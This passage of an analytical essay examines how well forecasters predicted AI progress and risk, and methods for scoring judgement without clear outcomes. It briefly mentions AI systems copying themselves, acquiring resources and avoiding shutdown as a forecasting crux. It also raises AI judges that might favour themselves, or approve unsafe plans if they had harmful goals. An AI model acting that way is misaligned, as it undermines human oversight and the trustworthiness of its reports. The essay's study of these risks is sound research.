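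Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that the people in the tournament who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues think people may look for evidence that supports their own view when an outcome is unlikely to embarrass them soon.

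That may be right, but honest people who disagree slightly about the present would produce the same pattern. Suppose one person expects some measure of AI's power to double every 12 months and another expects every 18. Their forecasts differ by about a quarter after one year and by a factor of 100 after 20 years. The first person's forecast will look extreme only at long range, even if neither person reasons more carelessly about the distant future.

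### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

Neither side in the tournament changed the other's views much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments about AI, so in April and May 2023 the organisers ran a smaller study. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The other 11 participants were worried about AI. Most were either recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, or found through a wider search for AI safety researchers.

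The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which were questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's estimate of the risk.

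The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions, on which people spent about ten minutes each, and four on which they spent about an hour. For every question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and what they would think about the main question if the answer were "yes".

Rosenberg and colleagues give an invented example of an excellent crux. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they will almost entirely agree.

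The participants found no question that good. Their best one was whether the evaluation organisation METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The table gives the answers of two participants whose disagreement would shrink by a typical amount. The names are aliases.

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
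|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe, estimated in 2023 | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that METR reaches this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A "yes" would make them disagree more, because it would alarm Yael and hardly affect Blake, while a "no" would bring them closer by reassuring Yael. Yael cannot expect to be reassured on average, since the two possible later estimates, weighted by Yael's probabilities for each answer, average to the current 22.9%. But Blake thinks a "no" is more likely than Yael does, and by Blake's probabilities the gap should shrink to an average of 20.9 points. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two people's probabilities and measured the change on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, the question should remove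 about 5% of the disagreement, equivalent to reducing the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

Questions about what AI can do were mostly poor cruxes. One was whether, by 2030, AI would supply the key pieces of a solution to either a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list, or the Collatz conjecture. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. The answer would make little difference to either group's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The concerned participants' median estimate would be 20% after a "yes" and about 24% after a "no", and the sceptics' would be 0.12% and 0.10%.

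The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and Claude's proof of it seems to meet the question's terms, although the judges would have to decide how much of the proof to credit to Alpöge. If they accept it, the people least worried about AI will have made the better forecast about one of its most impressive achievements. Anyone who treated accuracy about AI's abilities as a guide to AI risk would then have to count this in the sceptics' favour, but almost nobody in the study thought the two were closely connected.

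The groups agreed about much of what AI would be able to do. The median participant on each side gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. But the concerned participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The groups' estimates of the risk over the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance of a range of very bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%.

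Each group would be most influenced by its own kind of expert. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned participants, it was whether well-known AI safety researchers would become less worried. If three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the typical concerned participant would lower their own to 6%, while the typical sceptic would not change theirs.

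After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median had fallen from 25% to 20%. The discussions contributed little to this small convergence. The study began shortly after GPT-4 came out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. Each side could summarise the other's main arguments accurately, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well.

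A study of 22 people chosen because they disagreed cannot show how most people would respond. Ten minutes is also little time to decide how an event would change one's view of the next 75 years, and the participants may have predicted their own reactions poorly. For example, they gave little weight to questions about government policy, but several then changed their estimates because of policy news. They may also have imagined different events for the same question. A worried person asked about an AI that avoids being shut down may picture one that defies a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless laboratory test that technically counts.

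The organisers did not ask how people would respond to several answers at once, so a set of cruxes might explain much more than 5%. But the participants had strong reasons to look for a single decisive question, and they had not found one after considering 250 ideas. In this dispute, a good score on questions that end in 2030 would not resolve most of the disagreement about 2100.

### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

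Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which explains AI to a general audience, asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people did. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the respondents as mostly junior. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

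They predicted the results of most benchmarks well.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research (a human baseline scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |

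The FrontierMath forecast was especially good, because the best score rose from 2% when the survey opened to 24% after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Some people expected low scores on Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to report that their models were good at hacking. A median can be close even when many individual forecasts are far off, so the table is better evidence of the group's accuracy than of any one member's.

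Forecasters did less well on questions about AI's effects. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion explains only part of the error, because many people expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. They overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, and it did.

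People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made slightly less accurate forecasts than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. Those who expected it by 2030 had tended to predict higher benchmark scores for the year ahead, but the two groups' predictions were too close for one year's results to show which group had the better view.

Two people can also agree completely about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Suppose both expect AI to pass every current benchmark by 2028. One thinks AI will then need two more years to learn whatever the benchmarks leave out, and the other thinks it will need twenty. They expect AGI in 2030 and 2048, but they will give the same answer to every forecasting question about benchmarks. The likelihood ratio between their views is always 1, so these questions would not help anyone choose between them, however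 many were asked.

Epoch AI describes a dispute of this kind between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was about 2031 when the two compared views, while Erdil has argued that it is decades away. They disagree largely about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI. RE-Bench shows why this is hard to settle. Its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once, so a system that scores above the human baseline may still be unable to do a researcher's job.

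To test the part they disagree about, Lifland and Erdil would need questions about the gap between benchmarks and work. Cotra, who came third in the survey, included some questions closer to this gap in her predictions for 2026, such as whether AI could organise a wedding. Revenue is another possible measure, since customers pay for what a system does for them, not for its scores. It grew faster than the forecasters expected, which suggests that AI was becoming more useful than they thought. But a company can earn a lot by helping people do their jobs, so high revenue does not show that AI can do those jobs alone.

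### Eighteen months of underestimates

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Many of the forecasts came from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 was also well above average, but AI had scored 53% a year before then. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised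 revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. That was slightly later than the date implied by the survey of Grace and colleagues a year before. Todd estimated a 7% chance that this would happen by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted in 2025 that AI would soon make such advances, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

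These results give some support to the judgement of people who work with AI, who had reasons for their optimism that a generalist could easily have missed. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which both machine learning researchers and superforecasters at first underestimated benchmark progress. By the second year, the researchers' forecasts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. This suggests that the researchers learned more from the first year's surprise.

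At the start of 2025, AI Digest readers forecast the year-end FrontierMath score, and their median was almost exactly right. Eight months later, Todd and most of the panel expected a score lower than that even for the end of 2026. A junior enthusiast who follows AI closely may therefore forecast benchmarks better than a more cautious person with a distinguished record.

Enthusiasm for a field helps forecasters only while progress is fast. All of Todd's examples depend heavily on the same acceleration in AI, so anyone inclined to expect rapid progress would have done well on most of them, whether or not they understood the reasons. The climate experts in the 2022 tournament were also enthusiastic about their field, but they did worse than the superforecasters. To separate knowledge from enthusiasm, researchers would need to test whether the AI experts can also foresee a slowdown, and these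 18 months contained none.

Expertise also did not help everybody equally. The researchers who gave a median date of 2054 had published at leading conferences, and they missed by 28 years. Company leaders see models before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones, so their success may come from private information. Todd's rule is that what these leaders expect in six months will happen in six to 18 months. That error is at most a year, but it can be a factor of three. If the same factor applied to a leader's forecast of AGI in five years, AGI could take five to 15 years.

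Some of the most optimistic outsiders predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later revision raised this to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. Its leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $65 billion.

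Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether AI's recent acceleration would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also didn't fully appreciate that, on a steady exponential trend, a benchmark score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate.

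As with Cotra's 2020 report, the mistakes could be seen only because the forecasts had numbers and dates. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, many readers dismissed the article as company hype, and Todd can now use the numbers to answer them. The best evidence that informed people judged AI progress better than superforecasters therefore comes from dated, numerical questions, which defenders of informed judgement sometimes consider unnecessary.

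Accuracy on short-term questions is evidence of good judgement about the speed of AI progress on tests and in sales. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now. A company leader who correctly predicted a FrontierMath score has not yet shown any special insight into what AI will do to jobs, or whether people will keep control of it.

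### Longer questions and other kinds of forecaster

AI systems now raise the same problem as human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best of them equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers do not yet know how much of this skill carries over to conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. The cruxes in the 2023 study were also conditional. Researchers can check an election forecast against the result, but they cannot observe what the market would have done if the other party had won.

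The next group of tournament questions ends in 2030, eight years after people answered them. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes these will show whether people who were accurate over one or two years are also accurate over five or eight, and whether those who forecast well over the longer period hold different views about long-term risk. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour if he does, but only about 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't. In either case, the experts' figure comes from only five people.

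## Scoring judgement when there is no clear outcome

The tournament asked forecasters to predict Nick Bostrom's opinion on whether AGI exists, because people may still disagree about the answer in 2030 but will be able to find out what he thinks. Other methods replace the missing outcome with skilled people's forecasts, survey results, a set of smaller events or an AI system's judgement.

### Named judges

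Forecasters state the probability that a judge will answer "yes", and organisers score them with the ordinary Brier score once the judge has answered. The question needs fewer rules because the judge can apply a vague word such as "general" in its usual sense. Private bettors do much the same when they choose an arbiter.

The drawback is that the forecast is partly about the judge. The chance that Bostrom affirms AGI is

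P(AGI exists) × P(he affirms it if it exists) + P(no AGI) × P(he affirms it anyway)

Suppose two forecasters agree that he would never say AGI exists when it doesn't. One gives AGI a 10% chance and is 90% sure that he would affirm it if it arrived. The other gives AGI a 30% chance but expects him to be cautious, and puts the chance that he would affirm it at 30%. Both therefore forecast a 9% chance that he affirms AGI, the figure that the tournament's experts gave, although one thinks AGI is three times as likely as the other does.

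According to Hadshar, the spread of the superforecasters' answers to this question shrank by 42% during the tournament, while the spread of the experts' answers roughly tripled. The experts may have come to disagree about AI or about Bostrom, and their answers do not show which. There were only five experts, so one person's change of mind could also explain the wider spread.

The person who invented a concept can be an especially suitable judge of whether it applies. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed an expert who suggested a warning sign based on Joe Carlsmith's definition of advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic position. The resulting question is whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. If he is unavailable, a panel will decide. Carlsmith knows what he meant by the definition,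 but the result also depends on how cautious he is, because the answer is "no" if he is 85% sure.

A panel's judgement depends less on one person's habits, but forecasts of it can be harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts what percentage of their panel would choose "rapid", over "moderate" or "slow", as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. One expert might answer 23% because they expect the panel to split that way. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would choose "rapid", and no chance that anyone would choose it otherwise. If the organisers penalise squared errors, 23% is the best answer for both. The organisers could ask directly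 how likely rapid progress is, but they could not score the answers.

### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring does without a judge. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing forecasters with good records into two separate teams and paying each person for predicting the other team's median. The payment falls as this number rises:

(own forecast − other team's median)²

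The method can handle questions about the distant future and the effects of policies. Ordinary conditional forecasts are misleading about policies. Someone who thinks masks save lives might still predict more covid deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when an outbreak is bad. Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with everything else unchanged. If the government doesn't impose it, nobody will observe the answer.

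They explain the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. They win a prize only if all three answers match. If everyone expects the others to write 0, nobody gains by working harder, and the same is true of 100 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, they can match her only by doing it too. Alexander argues more generally in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer becomes a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

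The example assumes that serious work leads everyone to the same number. In the 2023 study of AI risk, the sceptics and the concerned participants still had very different estimates after eight weeks of work. A forecaster whose pay depended on the median of a mixed panel would do best to find out how many people from each group were on it.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with real outcomes. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, covid cases in New York and the number of earthquakes. The researchers randomly assigned the forecasters to three groups. One group competed for prizes by getting close to the outcomes, another by getting close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery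 group's average, so lower is better.

| Group | Error of best guess | Error of whole range of estimates | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring produced best guesses as accurate as those from ordinary scoring, and slightly less accurate ranges. But the superforecasters were competing to match the real outcomes, so the people predicting their forecasts had an accurate target. The experiment does not show what happens when two teams have only each other to match.

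The second study did use two such teams, each with about a dozen proven forecasters. In August 2020 they estimated how 13 policies would affect US covid deaths. The teams ranked the policies in a very similar order (a rank correlation of 0.83 for that year). They expected the largest effect from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they estimated would save more than 40,000 lives in 2020. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, although many real orders were less strict than the one in the question.

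The teams also forecast total deaths, which anyone could check later. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. Independent teams can therefore agree closely about a set of policies while being too optimistic about the epidemic.

Reciprocal scoring gives people with unusual views a reason to hide them. Suppose that in 2022 someone thought AI had a 50% chance of winning olympiad gold in 2025, while the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. If this person had been scored against the superforecasters, answering 50% would have brought a penalty of 0.23, and answering 2.3% would have brought none. Ordinary Brier scoring would have favoured the 50% answer after AI won gold, with a penalty of 0.25 compared with 0.95 for 2.3%.

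Karger and colleagues include this pull in their mathematical model. A forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects the others to say. If she weights the two equally, estimates 30% and expects the others to say 2%, she reports 16%. A larger prize makes her work harder but also moves her report closer to what she expects from the others. The conflict disappears in the model because every forecaster receives unbiased information and knows nothing else about the others, so her best guess of their average is her own estimate. The assumption that she knows nothing else about them usually fails in arguments about AI, where people know what the other side thinks.

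Karger and colleagues worry less about facts that only one person knows. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an untranslated article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But people can find an argument without accepting it. After the covid study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, with an average difference of about 15%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on answers in advance, so organisers need to keep team membership secret.

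A variant of reciprocal scoring puts less pressure on people to conform. Researchers identify several schools of thought, as others have done for views of China, and score forecasters on how well they predict what each school will say. In the dispute over AI risk, a forecaster would predict the sceptics' median and the concerned group's median separately, and could score well without sharing either view. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, extend reciprocal scoring to other matters that have no objective answer, such as which questions are most informative and which explanations are most insightful.

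### Answers that are more common than people expect

Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 to encourage honest answers in surveys. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns

log₂(share who gave it ÷ share that respondents predicted)

Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether language models understand what they read. If 45% say "yes" and the average prediction was 40%, each "yes" earns 0.17 points and each "no" loses 0.13. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions. (Prelec averages the predictions with a geometric mean.)

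The rule works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A researcher who thinks that models understand might expect 50% of colleagues to say "yes", while one who disagrees might expect only 33%. The average prediction will fall in between. Each therefore expects their own answer to be more common than the average prediction, and expects to score best by giving it honestly. Under reciprocal scoring, someone with a rare opinion lowers their score by reporting it, but under this rule they raise it if the opinion is less rare than people predict.

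*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to know those, and people whose pay depended on their scores answered more truthfully.

Researchers who sincerely share a mistaken view will all score well if that view is more common than they predicted. The theory also assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they infer from their own opinions, which is doubtful when enthusiasts and sceptics have argued for years. A group could also raise its own scores by agreeing to give the same surprising answer.

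### Many small questions about one large one

The answers to several smaller questions can provide evidence about a claim that nobody can settle directly. Organisers choose the questions whose answers should change beliefs about the claim the most, as in the 2023 search for cruxes.

To find such questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the risk, then suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would greatly raise the estimate. The interviewee chose one event, imagined that it had happened, gave a new estimate and repeated the exercise for later dates. This sequence of events and estimates is called a conditional tree. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions and asked eight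 superforecasters to rate them.

They measured each question by its value of information. If a person's probability for the large claim is p before an answer and q after it, the answer is worth

q × log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The value of the question is the average value of its two answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. Suppose you put the risk at 10% and give a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing. You would move to 30% if it appeared and to 5% if it did not. The answers are worth 0.222 and 0.024 bits, for a weighted average of 0.064. Your uncertainty at 10% is 0.469 bits, so you expect the question to remove about 14% of it. An event that would change your mind completely but almost certainly won't happen has little value by this measure.

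No real question scored as high as this invented one. Learning the answer to the best one, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively, would remove 6.34% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. The second best, at 3.55%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would do something on the scale of freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of those, about a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether a machine will pass a Turing test, scored 0.27%, and another, about machines matching human intelligence, scored 0.14%.

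Among questions ending in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people did not write the popular questions to predict extinction. It also relies on answers from eight people, who were mostly sceptical about the risk and often answered in under a minute.

Different groups need different questions, as they did in the 2023 study. The experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed cared more about whether developers could make AI pursue the intended goals, while the superforecasters cared more about actual harm. When people divide up the world in different ways, one suggestion in *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* is to put your own probabilities into another person's tree and see what estimate comes out. If it differs from your usual estimate, you may have overlooked part of the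 problem.

Clusters of questions can mislead when the answers depend on each other. Suppose you think there is a 25% chance that AI can manage long projects without help, and you choose three indicators: AI organises a wedding, runs a small shop for six months, and manages a house renovation. Each has a 60% chance of success if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so one success has a likelihood ratio of 3 and would raise your estimate to 50%.

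If the three predictions are independent once you know whether the claim is true, three successes have a likelihood ratio of 3³, or 27, and raise your belief in the claim to 90%. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that all three succeed or fail together because they depend on the same thing, such as whether AI can use ordinary booking and payment systems, and a 20% chance that they are independent. The chance of three successes is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6³ = 52% if the claim is true, and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2³ = 16% if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls to about 3.2, barely more than the 3 you would get from one success.

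| Successes | Belief if the indicators are independent | Belief if they are strongly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 52% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 0 | 4% | 13% |

When the indicators are strongly correlated, two successes out of three are better evidence than three. A mixed result shows that the indicators did not all depend on the same thing, so you can count each one separately. However, the chance of a mixed result in this case is only about 11%.

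McCaslin and colleagues looked for such connections by asking superforecasters about combinations of answers to four questions. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024, so asking about every combination is impractical for a large cluster. Organisers can instead choose indicators that would fail for different reasons.

### AI systems as question writers and judges

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could make large clusters of questions much easier to produce. It started with 2,500 texts, mainly news articles. AI agents searched the web, drafted questions from each text and added detailed rules, producing 14,073 questions. Other agents checked whether each question was worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to settle online. The system kept only questions with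 the highest rating on all three checks, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed.

In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, which went to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. An expert forecaster then checked a random sample of 100 questions, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four mistakes. Two answers were wrong, and the system had answered two questions that it should have cancelled because the required data did not exist.

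From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system gets 4.9% of answers wrong (plausible range 1.6% to 9.8%). They also estimate that 3.9% of its questions need cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, though their range extends to 8.4%. An error rate of 4.9% matters when scores are close. A forecaster who knew every outcome and always answered 0% or 100% would get an average Brier score of 0.049 instead of 0, while the two best AI forecasters in the study were 0.015 apart.

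The agents had trouble with databases that required filling in a form, and with minor events that nobody would report. For instance, the Gemini agents wrongly settled a question about additions to a US sanctions list because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. Using several copies of one model gives limited protection against errors, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Two agents with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while an agent with different instructions disagreed with each of them on at least 100.

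The questions covered 12 topics, including court cases, hurricanes and the war in Gaza, but not AI. Error rates may be higher for claims about AI, because many of those claims concern abilities that nobody has documented. One example is the birthday party question, which Cotra's two AI models answered differently.

Relying on an AI system's verdict about whether AI understands what it reads is also circular, because the verdict deserves trust only if the system understands the question and the evidence. People on both sides could still accept the system's report that a model solved a problem on a certain date, and then decide for themselves whether the solution shows understanding.

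An AI judge may also favour systems like itself. Gemini 3 Pro made the most accurate forecasts in the study by Bosse and colleagues, and it also resolved most of the questions. If it misread a question in the same way when forecasting and when resolving it, the mistake would have improved its score. There is no sign that this affected the ranking, but a company that wants to show its model can reason should not use that model to judge the results.

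The problem is worse for questions about safety. In the market *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, traders gave a 35% chance that, a year after AGI arrives, leading researchers and AIs will say they have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. The market's creator plans to settle it mainly by asking three leading AI systems. A "yes" would be least reliable if those systems had harmful goals, the case that worries people most, because they might approve an unsafe plan.

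### Truth, trust and sincerity

Question clusters and conditional trees are best for finding out whether a claim is true, because they connect it to events that could be evidence against it. A named judge helps with this only if they are in a position to know the answer.

Reciprocal scoring is more useful for deciding whom to trust. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, scores of this kind identify good forecasters almost as well as real outcomes do, and organisers don't have to wait for them. However, these scores can easily miss someone who forecasts better than the panel. AI resolvers also help in deciding whom to trust, since they can settle the hundreds of questions that a reliable track record requires.

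The Bayesian truth serum is the only one of these methods designed to test sincerity. It gives a group a reason to answer honestly, but a low score does not show that a particular person lied. A bet on a named judge's decision can also show sincerity, but only about what the bettor expects the judge to decide. Someone who bets that Bostrom will say AGI has been achieved may privately think he will be wrong to say so.

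## How forecasting norms affect which AI debates get settled

Someone has to choose a question before anyone can score a forecast. People have argued for years about whether AI understands language and still haven't agreed on anything to forecast, but forecasters can predict results on a new benchmark as soon as it appears.

### Which questions get through

Users of sites such as Metaculus and Manifold can propose questions, and foundations and researchers also draw up lists of them. *Long list of AI questions*, whose compilers made recommendations to Open Philanthropy, separates questions that could go into a forecasting tournament from those that would take too much effort to settle, and calls the boundary "fairly arbitrary". Metaculus wants explicit and rigorous questions, so it would accept fewer questions than Manifold, which allows almost anything.

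Writers often narrow a question so that its answer can be checked. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander wanted to know whether a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would succeed. He instead asked an AI forecaster whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and it gave a 7% chance. But the project could prevent a third of all colds, which most people would call a success, and the answer to his narrower question would still be "no".

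A strict rule can also exclude an event much like the one people had in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts about AI roughly once a month. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

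An open forecasting question still needs people who want to answer it. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if AI causes a certain harm by 2050, and you think the harm is 60% likely. If you could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the ticket is worth only about 19p to you in 2026 (60p ÷ 1.05²⁴). Most traders would rather bet on something that ends next month, and anyone who reads the 19p as a 19% probability will be badly misled. Researchers who automate question writing have also preferred questions that are easy to settle. Bosse and colleagues note that earlier systems relied on regularly published data such as weather reports and share prices.

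Most early results come from questions that end soon. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, includes questions that end from a week to ten years ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of these questions have ended, and that those are mostly short-term ones about data series such as interest rates and temperatures.

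Commentators quoted some of these results too broadly. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the median superforecaster on a preliminary table that covered only data series. Some commentators announced that AI had caught up, but by mid-April only one of the four was still ahead. On questions about wider events, superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in this comparison, but anyone can check which questions the table included.

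### Counting the panel's questions

LEAP's questions can be used to test whether requiring clear resolution confines forecasters to benchmarks. The table classifies 25 questions whose results the institute highlighted in *Introducing LEAP*, which covers the first three surveys, and in its posts about the fourth, eighth and ninth surveys. Closely related questions, such as two about the same benchmark, count as one.

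| Subject | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 3 | FrontierMath, hard programming problems |
| Other signs of capability | 3 | Solving a Millennium Prize Problem, AGI |
| Adoption | 5 | Working hours that AI assists, driverless taxi rides |
| Economy and infrastructure | 7 | Hiring of junior staff, data-centre capacity |
| Risk and regulation | 5 | Cybercrime losses, a catastrophe that kills 10% of people |
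| Broad effects on society | 2 | Whether AI will matter as much as electricity did |

Only three of the 25 questions concern benchmark scores, while 12 concern adoption or the economy. The proportions would differ for other surveys because each has a theme. All five questions on risk and regulation come from the ninth survey, for example, and the tenth, which the institute describes in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about possible benefits. But the count shows that forecasters can ask precise questions about much more than test scores.

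The institute has to work to get this variety of questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how it collects ideas from academic papers, forecasting sites, the public writings of AI leaders, an academic advisory board and the panel itself. It pays experts $2,000 for a year of surveys, each with five or six questions, so a question doesn't need to be popular to get answers.

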